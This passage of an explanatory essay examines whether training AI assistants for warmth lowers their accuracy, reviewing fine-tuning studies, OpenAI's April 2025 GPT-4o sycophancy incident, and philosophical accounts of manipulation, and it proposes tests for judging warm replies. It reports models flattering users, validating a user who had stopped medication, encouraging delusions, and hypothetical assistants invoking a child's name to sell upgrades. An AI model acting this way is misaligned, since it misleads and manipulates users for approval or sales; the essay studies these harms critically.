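*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (Shi, Mehreen and colleagues, 2026) added the missing comparison, a model trained on the same conversations with their tone unchanged. The study made this comparison for three small models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. It used 15,870 conversations from the same source as Ibrahim and colleagues, about ten times as many as they had used. In a second experiment, models were trained on 4,803 examples resembling the test questions. Some learned to be warm throughout, while others learned to suit their tone to the subject, such as being direct for mathematics and warm for emotional support.

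The table gives the average score across the three models, calculated from the paper's results. The honesty test checks whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise states as true. The last row shows how often the models declined to side with the user's stated view.

| Test (% of answers) | Original | Chats, tone unchanged | Chats, warm | Matched examples, warm | Matched examples, varied tone |
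|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | 76 | 69 | 71 | 76 | 74 |
| General knowledge | 56 | 49 | 50 | 55 | 56 |
| Medical exam | 64 | 59 | 59 | 64 | 61 |
| Honesty under pressure | 50 | 46 | 55 | 35 | 52 |
| Resistance to sycophancy | 5 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 8 |

Training on the chats reduced factual accuracy by about the same amount whether or not the replies were warm. Shi and colleagues conclude that the main cause is a mismatch between long, informal chats and single factual questions. This seriously challenges the claim that warmth itself makes models less accurate.

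However, it doesn't fully explain the earlier result. Training on the chats with their tone unchanged lowered the school mathematics scores of two of Shi's three models by 14 and 27 points. The warm models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained kept their mathematical ability, which suggests that their much lighter training caused far less forgetting. Shi and colleagues also used multiple-choice questions for medicine and misconceptions, whereas Ibrahim's models wrote their own answers. A friendly model has more opportunity to hedge, reassure or digress when it writes a paragraph than when it picks an option.

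Shi and colleagues also criticise the warmth score. When people compared two answers for empathy, the score matched their choice only 31% of the time, compared with 80% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Empathy and warmth are different, and the human ratings collected by Ibrahim and colleagues support the claim that their models became warmer, but the score is a poor tool for judging small differences.

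*Emergent sycophancy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an independent experiment that also had a neutral control. Its author trained models on 2,500 real questions with warm, cold or unaltered answers, then had each model talk with a simulated user who became increasingly deluded. The warm model encouraged the delusions more than the control did, and the cold model encouraged them less. The experiment used only nine scripts, and after reading some of the conversations, the author thought the models were more alike than different.

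One version of the training answers differed only by a compliment added at the start. The resulting model seemed slightly worse than the control, but the evidence was weak. A system prompt asking for compliments had a stronger effect, possibly because the model then wrote the rest of its answer to match the compliment.

The same author had trouble reproducing the false-belief result, since a user's wrong suggestion improved about as many answers as it made worse. The author also questions some of the grading. For a question about opening an umbrella indoors, the grader could mark a model wrong for mentioning that people consider it bad luck. The author didn't have the original code, so the replication may be at fault.

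Training for warmth can probably make a model less accurate and more agreeable, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the training method. The models in Ibrahim's study date from 2024, and Shi's fine-tuned models are far smaller than the ones behind popular assistants. No published replication appears to cover the leading models of 2026.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model that hundreds of millions of people used. The update was meant to make the default personality feel more intuitive and effective, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects some of the replies that users reported. When one user wrote that they had stopped taking their medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them for speaking their truth.

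OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's explanation. After fine-tuning a model on good replies, OpenAI uses *reinforcement learning*, in which the model's replies are scored and it becomes more likely to write the kind that scored well. The total score, or reward, combines signals such as whether a reply is correct, safe and popular with users. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons.

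A thumbs-down is a useful signal because it often means that something went wrong, but people can also press thumbs-up because a reply agreed with them. OpenAI believes that this change and others, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. It says memory of past conversations also made the problem worse in some cases. This is an early assessment, and OpenAI published no experiment that removed the changes one at a time.

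The update changed what the model said as well as its tone. OpenAI describes the model as "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions", which goes well beyond flattery. Ibrahim and colleagues set out to train for warmth alone, but OpenAI did not, so the episode can't show that warmth caused the model to agree with users. It does show how a model can learn both warmth and agreement when its training rewards users' approval.

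OpenAI's checks before release failed for a similar reason. The results of its standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. Asking users was unlikely to catch this fault, since people in Cheng's experiments were more inclined to return to a chatbot that took their side.

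OpenAI changed the system prompt on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o on Monday. The rollback took about a day. *GPT 4o sycophancy post mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, who praised the company for publishing its explanation but thought it was risky to use thumbs-up data at all.

### What developers have changed

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let problems with a model's personality block a release even when users like the model. It also planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Three months later, Georgetown Law noted that the company had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification. OpenAI has since made some of its testing public through the 2026 Model Spec Evals, but these don't measure how much warmth reduces accuracy.

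OpenAI also promised to let users choose from several default personalities, and published a help page on customising ChatGPT's personality later in 2025. Choosing a tone, like the 2026 Model Spec's deference to users' preferences, should let people opt out of the trend towards more relationship-seeking models. But Ibrahim and colleagues cite the help page as an example of the assumption that a company can change a model's style without affecting anything else, and users who pick a cheerful assistant presumably don't expect that choice to change the facts it gives them.

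Those choices make testing harder, because each personality could have its own errors. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), a review of current models, recommends testing how any change of persona affects factual accuracy and the tendency to affirm users' beliefs, in the field where people will use that persona.

The wording of a prompt can make a large difference. When Shi and colleagues told GPT-4o mini to be warm in every reply, its score on general knowledge fell from 73% to 62%. When they told it to be warm about feelings and direct about facts, it did better than under any other prompt they tried. Even with that prompt, the model sided with users 89% of the time on the sycophancy test.

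### Can a model be warm and accurate?

The warm models that Shi and colleagues trained on matched examples kept almost all of their factual accuracy, and five of six automated judges rated each of them more empathetic than its original. But their average honesty score fell by 15 points, and they remained highly sycophantic. The experiment had no version with a neutral tone, so practice on similar questions may have offset some of the accuracy lost to warmth. GPT-4o wrote the warm training answers from scratch, so they may have differed from the other answers in substance as well as style.

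The models that learned to vary their tone were more honest and slightly less sycophantic than the uniformly warm ones, but their empathy improved less consistently. Shi and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to reward one small model for empathy. In a single run, its empathy rose while its factual recall and honesty fell.

Another approach is to alter a model's internal activity, as Kirk and colleagues did with their steering vector. In *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) tried to raise warmth and lower sycophancy at the same time, mostly using Llama 2, a 2023 model. The directions for the two traits overlap, so steering a model away from sycophancy also makes it colder. The researchers transformed the model's activations to give each trait an independent coordinate, then adjusted the two separately.

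Sycophancy fell from 85% to 51.5%. The unsteered model scored 61.5% on warmth. Ordinary steering in both directions lowered that to 30%, and the new method brought it back up to 43%. The new method thus recovered some of the lost warmth, but it did not make the model both warmer and less sycophantic than the unsteered one.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training models on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as the replies of skilled therapists. Shi's varied-tone training didn't test this. It used a firm tone for the sycophancy examples and kept the warm tone for emotional support, so it included few examples of kindly telling someone they were wrong.

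## Is warmth a legitimate means of influence?

It could be wrong for a company to use an assistant's friendliness to influence people even if the assistant were always accurate. Philosophers disagree about when such influence is manipulation, and their definitions tend either to miss obvious cases or to include ordinary politeness. Four practical questions are more useful: whether the influence would still work if users were told about it, whether users would still change their minds if the same claims were made in a neutral tone, whether warmth helps people accept true claims more than false ones, and whose interest the influence serves. An ordinary greeting does fairly well on these tests. Mentioning a user's child to sell an upgrade does badly on the first and last, which matter most for a purchase.

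According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), experts often contrast manipulation with rational persuasion. Rational persuasion uses honest arguments, so that people authentically endorse their new beliefs. Manipulation influences people without their full awareness or understanding. Simon similarly describes persuasion as giving people reasons they can inspect and reject. A compliment fits neither category well because it isn't an argument, yet it is made openly and may be sincere.

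### Every message has a tone

The simplest defence of warmth is that it is a manner of speaking and not a means of influence. Every answer has a tone, even a plain one, which may seem cold to someone who has just described a frightening symptom. If a kind opening keeps that person reading until they learn that they should see a doctor, it has helped them take in the evidence.

Many other influences work without giving reasons and seem harmless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) gives the example of dressing up for a job interview. One smart outfit is poor evidence of what a candidate is like from day to day, but few people would call wearing it manipulative. The philosopher Shlomo Cohen counts some harmless influences as manipulation, such as soothing a person's insecurities to make a conversation easier. He concludes that manipulation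 isn't typically bad, because people could hardly get along without this kind of manipulation.

Defenders of nudges, small changes to how people encounter a choice, have also argued that some influence is unavoidable. A cafeteria has to put something at eye level, so it may as well be the healthy food. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counters with the case of a man riding a crowded subway to a job interview. He can't avoid bumping into other passengers, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival candidate out of the door. Similarly, every assistant must have some tone, but a retailer that tests forty greetings and keeps the one that sells most is exerting far more influence than it has to.

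This reply shows only that inevitability is no excuse. The shove is wrong because the rival loses his interview, whereas a greeting chosen for its effect on sales may not harm Leila at all. Critics of warmth still have to explain what is wrong with it when it harms no one.

### When charm is manipulation

The encyclopedia begins with ten tactics that a man called Irving might try on Tonya after failing to persuade her with reasons. The first is to charm her into wanting to please him. Others include guilt trips, nagging and making her doubt her own judgement. All ten could reasonably be called manipulation, but it is hard to find anything they have in common.

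Concealment is one thing that might make influence illegitimate. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become so. They argue that people can take account of influences they know about and include them when explaining their own choices.

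When a retailer's assistant compliments Leila's question, she can see the compliment but not whether it makes her more likely to buy a dehumidifier, or whether the retailer chose it for that reason. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, points out that a theory that defines manipulation as hidden influence has to specify whether the goal, the psychological mechanism or the way someone produced the message must be hidden. If the goal must be hidden, the compliment probably isn't manipulative, because everyone knows that shops want to sell things. If the mechanism must be hidden, most effective warmth is suspect, because few people can tell how far a friendly tone has swayed them.

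Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, rejects the theory that manipulation must be hidden, since a guilt trip can be manipulative even when its target recognizes it. He also worries that if manipulation is thought to stop once people notice it, governments may find it easier to educate the public than to restrain the manipulators. Chan and Sengupta's research on flattery also casts doubt on the theory, since seeing through a compliment didn't fully undo its effect.

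Robert Noggle proposed a different theory in 1996, that manipulators try to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain ideals. A belief should be true, attention should go to what matters, and an emotion should suit the situation. On this theory, warmth is manipulative if a company uses it to make people feel indebted to an assistant that has done nothing for them, or to make them believe a claim that friendliness doesn't support.

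But charm doesn't always work by causing a false belief or an unsuitable emotion. Noggle's 2025 version therefore adds another kind of mistake, *akrasia*, or acting against one's better judgement. This could cover a user who thinks an upgrade is poor value but buys it because refusing would feel unfriendly.

Klenk's own theory is that manipulation is careless influence. A person or company acts manipulatively if two conditions hold:

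- they aim to make someone do, think or feel something by a particular method;
- they disregard whether that method reveals any reasons the person has to do so.

A developer can apply this to design by asking whether they would have chosen a feature even if it revealed no reasons to the user. Klenk's example is a meditation app that sends reminders. The app isn't manipulative if the designers chose the reminders because they help users see why a pause would do them good, but it is manipulative if the designers would have sent them anyway to increase use.

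This theory suits AI because it doesn't require anyone to intend the manipulation. *Rethinking Manipulation* explains that Klenk looks at the function of a design, which may differ from what anyone at the company intended. OpenAI's use of thumbs-up ratings in 2025 is a possible example. Training could favour replies that people liked, whether or not those replies gave them any reasons, even if nobody wanted a flattering model.

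The theory is also very broad. Much of commerce would count as manipulative, and so would much of parenting, such as getting a small child to do something without explaining why. Klenk accepts this because he doesn't think manipulation is always wrong. As a result, a developer who learns that a greeting is manipulative in his sense still doesn't know whether to remove it.

The same problem arises if warmth counts as manipulative whenever it changes a belief without bearing on whether the belief is true. A nurse's kindness has no bearing on whether a vaccine works, but she hardly seems to wrong a patient who listens to her because of it. Some philosophers have therefore stopped looking for a definition. Anne Barnhill, for example, recommends identifying the feature that makes an influence seem manipulative and asking whether that feature is objectionable.

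### How El-Sayed and colleagues classify rapport

El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), a team mostly from Google DeepMind that includes Susser, take a similar approach in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*. They call an AI's output rationally persuasive if it is likely to influence people by giving them relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. They call it manipulative if it is likely to influence people by exploiting cognitive biases or misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade their decision-making.

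The researchers also distinguish two kinds of harm. Outcome harm results from what a person ends up doing, such as wasting money. Process harm is damage to the person's ability to decide for themselves, and it can occur even if the decision turns out well. They then rank six mechanisms of persuasion by their risk of process harm.

| Risk of process harm | Mechanism | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | Deception and lack of transparency | Posing as a human, false expertise |
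| Higher | Manipulative strategies | Fearmongering, gaslighting, threats |
| Intermediate | Anthropomorphism | Simulated emotion, a human name |
| Intermediate | Trust and rapport | Politeness, claimed shared interests, mirroring, praise, sycophancy, simulated empathy |
| Intermediate | Alteration of the choice environment | Defaults, selective facts |
| Lower | Personalisation | Remembering details, adapting to preferences |

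Trust and rapport rank in the middle because they can make people more receptive to both good arguments and manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues add that rapport with an AI always carries a risk of deception, because an AI may seem to have emotions and bonds with people when it has neither. Personalisation ranks lower because fitting an argument to a person can be part of reasoning with them. For example, someone in a hurry may want to know that the train is fast, while someone worried about the climate may care more about its emissions.

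The researchers intend the ranking only as a guide to what developers should study first, and it is sensible for that, but it is too coarse for judging a particular reply. The trust and rapport category includes both thanking Daniel for sending his business plan, which is polite, and telling him to sign a ruinous lease, which is sycophantic. Combining mechanisms can also change the risk. El-Sayed and colleagues note that personalisation can make other mechanisms more effective, so a low-risk use of memory could become more dangerous when an assistant uses it to seem affectionate.

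### Goodwill in people and in products

Another defence of warmth is that it does bear indirectly on the truth, because it is evidence of goodwill. An adviser who wishes Leila well is less likely to mislead her. Annette Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), argues that to trust someone is to rely on their goodwill, which is different from relying on their habits. Kant's neighbours used his routine as a clock. If he had overslept one day, they might have been disappointed, but he wouldn't have betrayed them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* makes the same distinction by noting that people rely on a chair without trusting it.

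Nobody can observe goodwill directly, so people look for signs of it. Bayes' rule gives the strength of a sign:

Odds of goodwill after a warm greeting = odds before × P(warm greeting, given goodwill) / P(warm greeting, given no goodwill)

Suppose 80% of human advisers who care about their customers greet them warmly, compared with 40% of those who don't care. A customer who started with even odds that an adviser cares should raise them to 2 to 1 after a warm greeting. But if retailers train their AI assistants to greet everyone warmly whether or not the advice is good, the greeting is no evidence of the advice's quality.

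Warmth can still be evidence even if it is trained. Nurses learn a good bedside manner, and patients don't usually conclude that their nurses are indifferent. A company that cares about its customers might also take more care over how its assistant treats them. Baier describes customers who rely on a shopkeeper's concern for profit to keep the food safe, but also trust him to want them unharmed. Leila could reasonably take a similar view of a retailer with a reputation to protect.

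But a retailer that doesn't care about Leila can produce a friendly tone just as easily as one that does. Advice that an indifferent company is less likely to give, such as telling her to mend the gutter before she buys a dehumidifier, would be better evidence that it cares. Praise could also be evidence if it depended on merit, but Vennemeyer and colleagues found that it does so only weakly. Warmth from a product is therefore much weaker evidence than warmth from a person, and in many cases probably no evidence at all.

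People may respond to a chatbot's warmth anyway. Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, argues that chatbots invite people to experience their output as if it came from someone with intentions, even when people don't believe it does. He describes a woman in a café talking to a chatbot as an old friend. It reassured her when she lost her job, and it was once oddly forgetful and shallow until somebody fixed the problem. She may feel that she is relying on a friend's goodwill, but how the chatbot treats her in the future depends on the company that runs it.

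### The benefit of the doubt

Warmth might also earn an assistant some of the loyalty that people show their friends. The philosophers Sarah Stroud and Simon Keller argue that being a good friend can require believing things against the evidence. On their view, as summarised in *Friendship and Epistemic Norms* (2013), good friends hesitate to believe bad reports about each other and look for kinder interpretations than they would for a stranger.

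In one of Stroud's examples, you hear that your friend Sam slept with someone and then cruelly ignored their calls. A stranger might simply believe it, but a good friend would look for another explanation. Keller argues that Eric should be open to seeing his friend Rebecca's poetry as she sees it, although their friendship is no evidence that the poetry is good. Warman (2019), in *The Epistemology and Ethics of Epistemic Partiality in Friendship*, defends a limited version of a double standard in which people need less evidence to think well of a friend and more to think badly of one.

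An assistant could attract this kind of partiality, since people in Kirk's trial came to see a relationship-seeking model as more of a friend. If one of them read that the model often gets tax rules wrong, they might want more proof before they stopped using it than they would want before giving up a calculator reported to be faulty. But people are entitled to choose their loyalties, and someone who has had months of good advice has grounds to doubt one bad report.

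But those months of good advice are ordinary evidence, and would justify the same confidence in an assistant the user disliked. Loyalty goes beyond the evidence, and the usual reasons for it seem to be missing here. A friend's suspicion could hurt Sam, who would presumably give that friend the benefit of the doubt in return. It is far from clear that an assistant can be hurt in this way, and the company that runs it hasn't promised users such loyalty. Some philosophers doubt that friendship requires biased beliefs even between humans.

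The partiality that Stroud and Keller describe also concerns beliefs about the friend. Eric may owe Rebecca a generous view of her poems, but not agreement about dehumidifiers. So even if an assistant were a friend, friendship would give people little reason to believe what the assistant told them about other subjects. The greater danger is that affection will make people slow to accept evidence of the assistant's faults, when they need that evidence to decide how far to rely on it.

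### Trust that depends on ignorance

In her essay, Baier argues that a relationship of trust is morally bad to the extent that either party relies on qualities in the other that would weaken if the other knew they were being relied on. In one of her cases, a wife who has broken her husband's trust relies on her ability to charm him into forgiving her. If he realised this, he would probably become harder to charm. Love, shared concerns and professional pride usually survive the knowledge that someone relies on them, and that knowledge may even strengthen them.

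A company that counts on people returning for its assistant's good advice could tell them so without losing anything, but it would be less willing to say publicly that it counts on their loneliness.

Baier acknowledges that the test has limits. It assumes that most people have enough self-respect to resent being used, and if they don't, some terrible relationships will pass the test. It considers only two parties at a time, whereas Leila is dealing with an assistant, a retailer and perhaps the company that trained the model. Baier also worries that the test barely applies to brief encounters, such as asking a stranger for directions, so it suits an assistant that someone has used for months better than it suits Leila's first visit to a shop.

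### Four practical tests

These arguments suggest four tests that a developer could apply without first settling the definition of manipulation.

1. *Disclosure*: would the warmth still influence people, without their resenting it, if they knew how it worked and why the company chose it? This combines Baier's test with the concern about hidden influence.
2. *Neutral tone*: would people have changed their belief as much if they had received the same information in a neutral tone? If so, the information was probably what persuaded them.
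3. *Truth*: does warmth raise acceptance of true claims more than false ones? If it does, it is helping people to understand or judge the evidence. If it raises both equally, it is only making them more agreeable.
4. *Interest*: who benefits, and would the company keep the warm wording if it helped users but did nothing for sales or engagement?

The disclosure test includes resentment because an influence can persist after disclosure even if people don't accept it. People who still feel good about a flattering store after seeing through the flattery may simply be unable to get rid of the feeling. A company that keeps its scripts for sounding sympathetic confidential, as OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec allowed, may never find out how its users would react to learning about them.

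### A greeting, a compliment and a child's name

Leila's greeting and Daniel's inflated praise are two cases. For a third, suppose Ruth uses the free version of an assistant to plan meals and once mentioned to it that her daughter Nia was starting school. When Ruth reaches her monthly limit, the assistant writes that it hopes Nia is loving her new class, and in the next sentence suggests that Ruth upgrade to the paid plan so that she and the assistant can keep cooking together.

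| Test | Friendly greeting | Inflated praise | Child's name before an upgrade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Passes | Fails, though the good feeling may last | Fails |
| Neutral tone | Probably passes | Fails | Passes for beliefs, perhaps not for the purchase |
| Truth | Probably no effect | Probably fails | Nothing to detect if every claim is true |
| Interest | Leila and the retailer | Mainly the company | Mainly the company |

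Leila already knows that shops train their staff to be friendly, so learning that the retailer wrote the greeting would hardly surprise her. Her opinion of the dehumidifier presumably depends on its features, not on the greeting. A greeting that comes before every answer can't help her tell good answers from bad ones, so on a strict reading it fails the truth test. But it probably affects her beliefs too little for this to matter. She gets a pleasant exchange, and the retailer may get a repeat customer.

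Daniel's assistant warns him about the rent on his café but calls him a born entrepreneur. If he learned that it writes this to almost everyone, he would have good reason to feel foolish. A neutral reply would have given him no reason to think he had a rare instinct for business, so that belief depends entirely on the praise, and it may lead him to discount an accurate warning. He may enjoy the compliment, but if he comes back for another while putting his savings into the café, the company gains more from it than he does.

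Deserved praise is much easier to justify. Daniel could learn exactly why the assistant praised his supplier quotes and still value the remark. The praise itself contains information that a neutral version would also have to include.

Ruth's case is different because she may end up with no false beliefs. The assistant could describe the paid plan's price and features accurately, and she might believe the same things about the plan whether or not the assistant mentioned her daughter, Nia. But the mention may change whether she buys it. If the company added a note explaining that it mentions customers' children because parents are more likely to upgrade after reading their child's name, many parents would be angry, and some would cancel.

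Mentioning Nia in the offer would be mostly unobjectionable if she had a nut allergy and only the paid plan could check recipes for allergens, because she would then be the reason to buy it. The company could tell Ruth exactly why it mentioned her daughter, and Ruth might be grateful. A rule about which details an assistant may store wouldn't distinguish the two versions, since the company would use the same stored detail to sell the same plan in both.

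### Where the tests disagree

The neutral-tone test is too strict on its own. Suppose a frightened patient ignores a plain message about a dangerous drug interaction but acts on a kind one. The patient's belief fails the test because a neutral tone wouldn't have sustained it, but it is true, it benefits them, and they would probably be glad to learn why the message was kind. This is the best case for treating warmth as something that helps people take in evidence, and a developer who removed all warmth that affects belief would lose that benefit.

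The same test is also too lenient, because a message can mislead people without being warm. The most persuasive assistant in the flood-barrier experiment had a neutral tone. The four tests assess only warmth, so an assistant could pass all of them and still be dishonest.

Disclosure and the user's interests conflict when an assistant manipulates a user for their own good. Suppose it pretends to be heartbroken whenever a user lights a cigarette, and the user quits. The user benefits, and everything the assistant wrote about smoking was true, but the influence might stop working if the user remembered that the heartbreak was designed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar case, in which Irving manipulates Tonya into not going back to an abusive partner. He may be right to do so, but it would have been better to find an honest way to help her. The same seems true of the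 assistant, which could have encouraged the user without pretending to suffer.

The truth test matters most when an assistant gives information. It has little to do with purchases like Ruth's, where nobody is mistaken about anything. When an assistant asks for money, time or personal information, the disclosure and interest tests matter more, and a company should drop a warm feature that fails both. Failing the neutral-tone test is a reason to examine a reply more closely, but not enough to condemn it.

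### Measuring the effect with paired replies

A developer can run the neutral-tone and truth tests in one experiment. Researchers would write a set of true claims and a set of false but believable ones, then put each claim in both a warm reply and a neutral reply. Each participant would see only one version of a claim, chosen at random, and then report whether they believed it.

The two replies must differ only in tone. Yazan and colleagues found this difficult in the flood-barrier experiment, where readability changed along with warmth. The researchers should therefore match the replies for length, reading level and confidence, and ask people who don't know the study's purpose to check that both make the same claims. They should also ask participants how warm each reply seems, since an ordinary "neutral" chatbot may already be fairly friendly.

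The neutral-tone test would compare how much a warm reply and a neutral one changed people's beliefs. If the warm reply moved belief by 10 points on average and the neutral one by 8, the neutral reply produced 80% as much change. Because these are averages, they can't show which individuals would have changed their minds anyway. Asking people again after two weeks would help show whether any extra effect of warmth lasts.

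The truth test requires a comparison of two differences:

T = acceptance of true claims after warm replies − acceptance after neutral replies

F = acceptance of false claims after warm replies − acceptance after neutral replies

Warmth passes the test if it increases acceptance of true claims more than acceptance of false ones. Suppose people accept 70% of true claims and 40% of false ones from a neutral assistant, and 76% and 52% from a warm one. Acceptance rises by 6 points for true claims and 12 for false ones, so warmth fails. Researchers should choose true and false claims that people find about equally plausible beforehand, because if people already accept 95% of the true ones, acceptance of those can rise by at most 5 points.

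In the quiz by Yazan and colleagues, warmth raised agreement with the chatbot about as much when it was wrong as when it was right, which gives little reason to think warmth is a legitimate means of influence.

Failing this test doesn't always leave people worse informed. If a share *p* of the assistant's claims are true, warmth changes the share of claims that people judge correctly by

pT − (1 − p)F

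With the figures above, if an assistant were right 90% of the time, the share of claims that people judge correctly would rise by 4.2 points (0.9 × 6 − 0.1 × 12), because they would accept more true claims and encounter few false ones. If the assistant were right only half of the time, that share would fall by 3 points. The break-even accuracy is two-thirds.

This is a real argument for making a very accurate assistant warm, but it depends on accuracy staying high and on believing a false claim being no worse than rejecting a true one. In the example, the share of all claims that are false and believed rises from 4% with the neutral assistant to 5.2% with the warm one. If training for warmth cut accuracy from 90% to 83%, about the loss that Ibrahim and colleagues found on plain questions, that share would reach 8.8%. For medical advice, the harm from these extra false beliefs could easily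 outweigh the benefit of users believing a few more true claims.

The experiment would need about 8,700 judgements to have an 80% chance of detecting a 6-point difference between T and F, assuming that people accept roughly half of the claims and that the judgements are independent. The quiz had about 1,200, which by the same calculation could reliably detect only a difference of about 16 points. Answers from the same person aren't fully independent, so the experiment may need more. It would still be a small study for a company with millions of users, though the company should recruit volunteers and correct the false claims afterwards instead of trying them on its customers.

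Fixed replies can't show how making an assistant warmer changes its own answers, so the developer should also check the accuracy of the finished warm and neutral versions. For a case like Ruth's, it would need to measure purchases as well as beliefs. It could show some users the upgrade offer alone and others the same offer after a mention of their child, then explain the difference to everyone who bought the plan and offer a refund. If parents in the second group bought more often and then asked for refunds more often, the company would have good evidence that the mention had led them to buy something they didn't want.
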